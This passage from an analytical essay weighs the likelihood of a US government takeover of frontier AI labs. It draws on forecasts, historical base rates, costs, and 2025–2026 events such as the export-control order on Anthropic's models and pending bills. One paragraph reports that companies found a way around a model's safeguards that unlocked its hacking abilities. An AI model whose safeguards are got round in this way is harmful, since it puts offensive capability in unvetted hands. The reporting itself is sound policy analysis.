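The dates in *AI 2027* were also less firm than its title suggests. In the original text, the authors' median dates for a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do all the programming work of a lab's best engineer faster and more cheaply, ranged from 2028 to 2030, although 2027 was the single most likely year in their model. In July 2025 they added a note that revisions had pushed the median back by 1.5 years, and in November they added another saying they did not know when AGI would arrive. In the story, the joint committee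 comes seven months after the superhuman coder. If that gap held, the revised median would put the committee around 2030, too late for Metaculus' question about a takeover before 2029. Both notes are from 2025, and the website refers readers elsewhere for newer forecasts.

The AI Futures Project has also revisited the assumption of a single leader. In its 2026 scenario *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, two American rivals are only a month behind OpenBrain, as several real companies seemed to be at the time. A smaller lead makes a forced merger more useful, because more capacity would be outside the leading lab, but also harder to arrange, because rivals who thought they could win would have less reason to accept token payments.

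### Does alarm lead to a takeover?

Aschenbrenner's forecast requires officials to become seriously alarmed, decide that lighter measures are not enough, and then choose a single national project. The overall probability is the product of the probabilities of these three steps, each conditional on the ones before it. For example, someone who gave them 80%, 50% and 50% would arrive at 20%. Aschenbrenner argues mainly for the first step, although most of the doubt is about the other two.

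The main alternative to his forecast is that the government will take only the powers it decides it needs. People who expect soft nationalization usually argue this, and they have an answer to each of his complaints about private labs. To prevent theft, the government can require security clearances, classify research and set standards for guarding data centres. It can station officials permanently inside a lab, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does at power plants. Board seats or a special share with a veto would restrain a chief executive, and licences for large training runs would let officials stop a dangerous one. A full takeover would add a fight with some of the world's largest companies and their shareholders, and could damage the competition that put American labs ahead. Even people who expect the lighter path can imagine exceptions, such as the government buying a small biotechnology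 company whose AI designs lethal viruses, though such a company would be much easier to buy than OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

*AI 2027* fits this account better than it fits Aschenbrenner's, because its officials respond to each shock by taking another limited power. There has also been a real case. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser 2026) recounts how the US government caused two of the country's most capable models to go offline worldwide for 18 days in June 2026. This drastic intervention did not require the government to own anything.

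The best reply is that powers over separate companies cannot make them act as one. Licences and inspectors might secure every lab but leave them racing each other, so the leader could not pause for three months without losing its place. Pooling computing capacity would require one project, or at least one authority that decides who gets the chips. Sceptics also call consolidation legally unlikely, but Hastings-Woodhouse thinks the Defense Production Act may allow it. If AI improved as quickly as Aschenbrenner expects, officials might not have time to try the lighter measures one by one.

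This reply is reasonable but incomplete, because the outcome depends on how fast AI advances. If the critical period lasts several years, the government can add powers gradually and will probably stop when it has enough. If it lasts a few months, the government may go straight to a merger, or may do very little because it has no plan ready. Rapid progress therefore makes the outcome more extreme without clearly making a takeover more likely. The dispute is also partly about terms, since the defence-contractor arrangement Aschenbrenner expects would meet many definitions of soft nationalization. The substantive disagreement is over whether there will be one project or several supervised companies.

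### The nuclear analogy

Aschenbrenner bases his confidence that officials will choose a single project largely on the atomic bomb. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. One important difference is that nuclear weapons have no counterpart to the public release of a general-purpose product. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the weapons would kill directly. The head of an AI lab can also decide alone to release a model, but the harm comes later, from users who turn it to malicious ends.

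The case for a state monopoly is weaker for AI than it was for the atomic bomb. The government could keep the bomb to itself at little commercial cost because nobody else had a legitimate use for one, whereas much of AI's value comes from millions of people using it. Aschenbrenner argues that civilian uses can wait until the danger has passed, but companies that already depend on AI products would find the delay far more costly than the aircraft industry did in the 1940s.

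Gibbons does think the comparison helps in one respect, because it draws attention to the danger of giving one person so much responsibility. Aschenbrenner would agree, and wants to move that responsibility from chief executives to the government. But Gibbons's example shows that this might not solve the problem, because the president's sole authority over nuclear weapons is controversial too, and members of Congress have proposed legislation to limit it.

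Defenders of the analogy can reply that it need not be exact to be useful. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of 43 scholarly works, concludes that historical analogies can inform policy even when the technologies differ substantially. A stronger reply for forecasting is that a project becomes more likely if enough people in government think in terms of the analogy, whether or not it is sound. In February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". But a slogan is weak evidence of a plan, and officials can use this one for programmes that leave the labs alone.

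In *Against historic normalization*, the historian Adam Tooze (2026) argues that people reach for history when they are uncertain and tend to choose stories with reassuring endings. The Manhattan Project is a story in which the government saw the need to act, organised itself and succeeded. Aschenbrenner does not assume that his project would go as well, but the analogy makes it easy to forget that Washington may never get organised at all.

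### Who could pay for it

Another argument for a national project is that only a state could afford one. In July 2025, Berg and Ho estimated what such a project might cost in *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, published by the research group Epoch AI. They define the project by three features: the US government starts it, it consolidates private AI resources such as computing capacity, and it spends a share of GDP on computing similar to that of the Manhattan Project or the Apollo moon programme at its peak. They do not predict or recommend one.

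The Manhattan Project cost about 0.4% of GDP at its peak, a share equal to $122 billion in 2025. Apollo-era spending on NASA peaked at about 0.8%, or $244 billion. Berg and Ho estimate that a project on this scale could train a model with 2 × 10^29 computing operations by the end of 2027, about 10,000 times as many as GPT-4 used and roughly two years ahead of the current trend. Its 27 million chips would draw 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. They think the government could secure that much power, partly by giving the project priority under the Defense Production Act.

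Private companies have since gone well past these sums. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (October 2026) puts planned capital spending for 2026 at about $220 billion for Amazon, up to $205 billion for Alphabet, about $170 billion for Microsoft and up to $145 billion for Meta. The total is up to $740 billion:

740 / 122 ≈ 6.1

The four companies are therefore spending about 2.4% of American GDP, using the GDP figure implied by Epoch AI's estimate. That is about six times the Manhattan Project's peak share and three times Apollo's. The comparison is rough because the total includes warehouses, data centres abroad and computers that serve ordinary cloud customers. But even if only a sixth of the money went to AI computing in the United States, that spending would match the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP.

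The claim that only a state could pay for AGI is wrong, at least while investors are willing to fund the companies. A $122 billion government project would have little more than half of what Amazon alone plans to spend. The Genesis Mission, a federal programme, combines Energy Department resources with those of technology companies. A December 2025 opinion article in the South China Morning Post argued that the state, which owned the Manhattan Project in the 1940s, is a "mere tenant" of private infrastructure in this one.

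This is less of a problem for Aschenbrenner's case than for the popular version, because his rests mainly on security and command. The government could contribute the power to combine what the companies have already built. Berg and Ho estimate that consolidation alone would give the largest project four to five times as much computing capacity, and would probably bring progress in scaling forward by about a year. In *AI 2027*, the corresponding figure is two and a half times. No company can force its rivals to hand over their data centres, however much money it has. A president with enough legal authority perhaps could, but would then have to compensate the owners of some of the most expensive infrastructure ever built, or persuade them to join.

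## What past technologies and the government's conduct since 2025 show

### A base rate from past innovations

The US government's past control of important technologies offers one check on the forecasts. Bill Anderson-Samways, co-author of the IAPS workshop report, compiled a list of innovations made between 1886 and 2023, including the computer and the first synthetic virus. According to a later analysis of that list, the government controlled 28% of them.

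Anderson-Samways looked for three kinds of technology that might resemble AGI: general-purpose technologies, ambitious goals that a serious scientific field set itself and reached, and technologies with both civilian and military uses. The analysis counts the government as in control if it could take at least half of the important decisions about development and deployment just before the first success. A joint project with a company can qualify, but ordinary regulation cannot. Some technologies had several developers, so the totals include fractions:

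| Group of innovations | Government-controlled | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 7.7 | 27.5 | 28% |
| Made during the world wars or the Cold War | 5.4 | 15.5 | 35% |
| Made in peacetime | 2.3 | 12 | 19% |
| Costly (a share of GDP worth over $1 billion today) | 3 | 8 | 38% |
| Cheaper | 4.7 | 19.5 | 24% |

AGI will probably be expensive, so the analysis also tries giving each costly project three times the weight of a cheaper one:

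(3 × 3 + 4.7) / (3 × 8 + 19.5) ≈ 31%

A separate adjustment for geopolitics gives 30% if the next ten years bring a cold war between the United States and China, and 20% if they are peaceful. Adding the two adjustments together would count some of the same effect twice, since war is one of the main reasons governments pay for costly projects.

These differences rest on very few cases. Recoding one costly project would nearly close the gap between costly and cheaper projects, and recoding two or three wartime innovations would nearly close the gap between wartime and peacetime ones. One critic also objected that the list records no government control over the aeroplane, although Boeing, Lockheed and Grumman worked for the government during the Second World War, and none over the decoding of the human genome, although the government started the Human Genome Project and largely funded and directed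 it. The critic also found the list arbitrary because it sets a field such as nanotechnology beside one narrow technique for modifying viruses.

The analysis's author replied that the labels are imperfect but reasonable on average, and that most of the omissions were due to lack of time. The aeroplane gets a zero because the Wright brothers had no government affiliation when they invented it. The critic answered that, by this logic, AI is already a private invention, because the pioneers of neural networks worked with little government involvement. The author responded that a mixture of stages is acceptable because nobody knows which stage of AGI development will be crucial.

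The critic's argument is more convincing, because the forecasts are about who controls a mature and powerful system, not who had the first idea. Counting both the aeroplane and the genome as fully government-controlled would raise the base rate from 28% to about 35%. That is close to the workshop's 34%, but the agreement means little because participants saw similar historical data before giving their final estimates.

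The base rate also can't tell us how likely nationalization is, because it measures how often the government led the development of something, not how often it took over a company that was already doing so. It doesn't support the workshop's preference for contractors either. Government employees, counted here to include the Manhattan Project's staff, completed 78% of the government-controlled innovations themselves. But an AI project today would start under different conditions, because the people and computers are in private companies.

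### The record since 2025

The US government has intervened a good deal in AI companies since 2025, and politicians have proposed much more. None of this had caused a forecasting question about a government takeover to resolve "yes" by early December 2026.

| Date | Action or proposal | Form of involvement | Effect on forecasting questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Genesis Mission | Government research programme with willing companies | None |
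| February 2026 | Pentagon's threats against Anthropic | Threat of compelled work, then exclusion from contracts | None |
| June 2026 | Export-control order on two Anthropic models | Temporary veto | Arguably met half of Manifold's test for soft nationalization |
| June to October 2026 | Talk of small government stakes | Equity stake | Would settle only markets on stakes |
| June 2026 | Senator Sanders's 50% public stake | State ownership, just short of a majority | Could settle soft nationalization as yes |
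| December 2026 | Three bills on frontier AI | Rules and vetoes | Could settle the veto question, and perhaps soft nationalization |

#### The Genesis Mission

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order on 24 November 2025, comparing its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's. The order directs the Energy Department to link the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data in one platform and train AI models on it to speed up research. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were among the companies that agreed to take part.

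The mission resembles an AGI project mostly in its rhetoric. Its goal is to speed up science, and it leaves the building of more general systems to the companies. It doesn't merge the labs, move their researchers to a secure site or take over their computing capacity. It could give the Energy Department experience that a later project would need, but a forecaster who counted it as an AGI Manhattan Project would have to count almost any large federal AI programme as one too.

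#### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The dispute began when Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, as LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* reports. Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force the company to drop its limits. At the end of February 2026, he instead declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label the government had never applied to an American company.

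The two threats contradict each other, because compulsion implies that the military cannot do without technology that the designation treats as too risky to buy. Hegseth also said the government would keep using Anthropic's models for another six months.

The damage the designation could do depended on its legal reach. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic. Amazon and Microsoft have military contracts and supply much of Anthropic's computing capacity, so that rule could have ended its time as a frontier lab. Anthropic argued that the designation applied only to the use of its models on Pentagon contracts. *Mantic Monday*, a post that *AI 2027* co-author Scott Alexander wrote days later on Astral Codex Ten, reported that the lawyers who had commented seemed to agree with the company. Traders seemed to agree as well, since their prediction of Anthropic's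 value when it went public fell from about $550 billion to $475 billion but recovered within a day or two.

In the first court rulings, a federal judge in California suspended the designation in March, and an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel one in April. Anthropic kept its owners, its computing capacity and most of its customers, and it was soon testing new models with the government again.

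The episode is mixed evidence about whether the government would take over a lab. It showed that officials would threaten a leading lab with an emergency law over a contract dispute, even without a war or AI disaster. But when the company refused, the government tried to stop buying from it, which is close to the opposite of taking it over. OpenAI quickly agreed to supply the Pentagon instead, which shows why the government has less reason to compel a lab when several make similar products.

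#### The June export-control order

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not separate users by nationality on a shared cloud service, so it switched off both models for everyone, three days after Fable 5's launch. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that this was, by several accounts, the first export control on specific AI models rather than on chips and other hardware.

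The administration accused Anthropic of recklessness, and the two sides disagreed about the danger. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that gave access to the stronger model's full hacking abilities. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic replied that the demonstration it had seen revealed only a few minor, previously known flaws that other public models could also find. It said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

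The department lifted the order on 30 June. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his office had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. It was unclear what Anthropic had changed, according to *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (Axios, 2026).

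*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) noted that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, and OpenAI did so. With Anthropic obeying an order and OpenAI a request, officials had something close to a veto over the release of frontier models for a few weeks.

This order is the most important event of the period for forecasters. A year earlier, Metaculus users had given only a 10% chance that, before 2028, the government would gain a formal veto over model releases. The administration used an old law to get much of the effect of a veto, which had seemed to require a new law. A single order against one company probably still isn't enough to resolve the question as yes, because a formal veto suggests a standing power to approve models before release.

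The order came closer to soft nationalization than the headlines suggested. Approval of foreign customers is one of Manifold's conditions on operations, and Anthropic needed a licence to serve any foreigner while the order was in force. If the government had also held a special share with a veto, or put two directors on the board, a trader could have argued that the market should resolve yes. The order never came close to hard nationalization, since Anthropic still decided what to train and kept selling its other models.

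#### Equity stakes

The government took about 10% of Intel in 2025, using grant money that Congress had already approved. It has since also acquired shares in miners and quantum computing companies, often in return for federal money that didn't originally require companies to give up shares, according to Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026).

The push to extend this policy to AI came partly from OpenAI. NOTUS's *Trump's Plan to Meet With AI Companies Was News to AI Companies* reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, first pitched Trump on the idea of handing over shares in early 2025. In April 2026 the company proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" that would let people share in AI's profits, according to American Action Forum's *AI Brought to You by the Feds*. By July, Altman was suggesting that each leading AI company give up 5% of its equity, according to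 Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (2026).

On 5 June, Trump told reporters that making the public a partner in AI companies "would be a beautiful thing" and that he had spoken to all of them. But NOTUS found that Anthropic had not yet discussed the idea, and both Anthropic and the administration later denied talks about a stake in the company. In an interview with *TIME* on 28 September, Trump said no to nationalizing the labs. Asked why the government did not take shares in them as it had in Intel, he answered, "I might. Maybe I could do that" (Stan, 2026, *Trump tells TIME the US might take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*). He also warned that regulation could put companies out of business (TIME, 2026).

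The president's refusal deserves some weight because his term covers almost the whole period of Metaculus' takeover question, which runs to the end of 2028. It matters less for the Kalshi and Manifold questions, which run into the next presidency. His answer was also brief, and his officials had switched off two models that summer.

A 5% stake would not count as control on any of these platforms. It falls far below Manifold's threshold of 25% of the voting shares, and the Intel stake, which Trump treats as his model, came without a board seat. Such a stake could make a takeover less likely by giving the government a reason to protect the company's share price. But officials may find it easier to ask for more once the government owns part of a company.

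Intel is also an imperfect precedent. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* contrasts Intel, which was struggling and needed federal support, with the leading AI labs, which have had little trouble attracting investors. Quartz added that allies might begin to distrust American AI companies for their ties to the state, as Washington distrusts the Chinese company Huawei.

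In June, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a one-time 50% tax on the top AI companies, payable in stock that a public fund would hold. Axios' *Trump* (2026) contrasted this with the 1% to 5% that supporters in the industry had in mind. Sanders wants the shares to give the government influence as well as income, and says his bill would let it block corporate decisions that could harm Americans.

A 50% stake is just short of a majority, so it might not count as hard nationalization. If the shares carried votes, however, they would meet Manifold's condition on finance, and two public board seats would meet its condition on management, so the result would be soft nationalization. A Republican president is very unlikely to sign such a bill, but it has shifted the debate so that a 5% stake now looks moderate.

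#### The bills before Congress

Congress has shown more interest in supervising the labs than in owning them. On 23 July, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act with four cosponsors from both parties. They introduced it seven weeks after the first draft, a speed that *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* called astounding for AI legislation.

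*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) compares three major proposals, none of which had become law by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

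The MONITOR Act describes almost exactly what Metaculus means by a formal veto, and would probably resolve that question as yes if it took effect before 2028. The SAFE AI Act goes further. Its evaluators would meet the management condition in Manifold's market on soft nationalization if they were permanent and had broad oversight, and limits on capabilities would probably meet the operations condition. The market could then resolve yes because of a law that most of its supporters would call regulation.

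Timing may prevent this, because most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it passed. Even if Congress passed it in spring 2027, they would not begin until autumn 2028. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, which improves the bills' chances, but Trump would still have to sign them or Congress would have to override his veto.

### Who wants a takeover, and what it would cost

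Open calls for nationalization come mainly from the left, and they differ on when and how it should happen. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, want the government to step in only if the companies fail financially. (Nathan Sanders is not the senator.) They would move each company's research to a public body like a national laboratory and turn its data centres into a regulated utility, like water or electricity. They point out that Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already run public AI labs.

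The journalist Spencer Ackerman wants to nationalize the AI companies without waiting for a crash. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), published on 30 October, he argued that oligarchs should not control a weapon of mass destruction. Some readers took this for a bailout plan, so three days later he explained in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) that the owners should get nothing, and he proposed using the Defense Production Act. But the Act no longer allows requisition, and the Constitution requires compensation. Ackerman also mentions that none of the books that inspired him proposed nationalization, which suggests the idea is still far from the mainstream of the American left.

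David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI czar, thinks the labs have brought such demands on themselves. He blames chief executives for advertising AI's enormous risks without explaining its benefits, and said he could almost support Senator Sanders's plan as a "stupidity tax" (Ma 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'*). Ackerman's column lends him some support by citing an Anthropic researcher's estimate that AI has a greater than 10% chance of killing everyone within a decade. When a company's own staff give such estimates, people naturally ask why it should remain private.

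Sacks still opposes nationalization because he fears that a government AI would watch citizens, rewrite history and reward approved behaviour, and that conservatives would be among its targets. The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues more broadly, on free-market grounds, that every major technological revolution produces calls for political control. But the right is divided. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes months of attacks on AI companies by the broadcaster Steve Bannon, and polls showing growing unease among Trump's voters. That anger could build support for a takeover, though so far Republicans have directed it at job losses, copyright and child safety.

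Price is a more practical obstacle. Anthropic was worth roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day on the stock market, 19 November 2026, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (November 2026). By 4 December its shares had risen from 17% to about 45% above the offer price, implying a value of about $2.2 trillion. At that value, half the company would cost $1.1 trillion, nine times what a year of spending on the scale of the Manhattan Project's peak would cost today. This figure covers only one lab and excludes the premium that owners usually demand in a takeover.

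Even that sum would not buy the government control of Anthropic. Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (October 2026) explains that a trust elects most of the board, while a single share held for the founders carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. The government could own most of the company, which would meet the usual definition of hard nationalization, but it would still need the founders' consent or an act of Congress to direct it.

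A crash in AI companies' share prices would make ownership much cheaper. The government acquired about 61% of General Motors in 2009 while rescuing it from bankruptcy, and had sold all its shares by the end of 2013. Schneier and Sanders have a similar opportunity in mind, but investors would first have to lose faith in companies they now value in the trillions of dollars.
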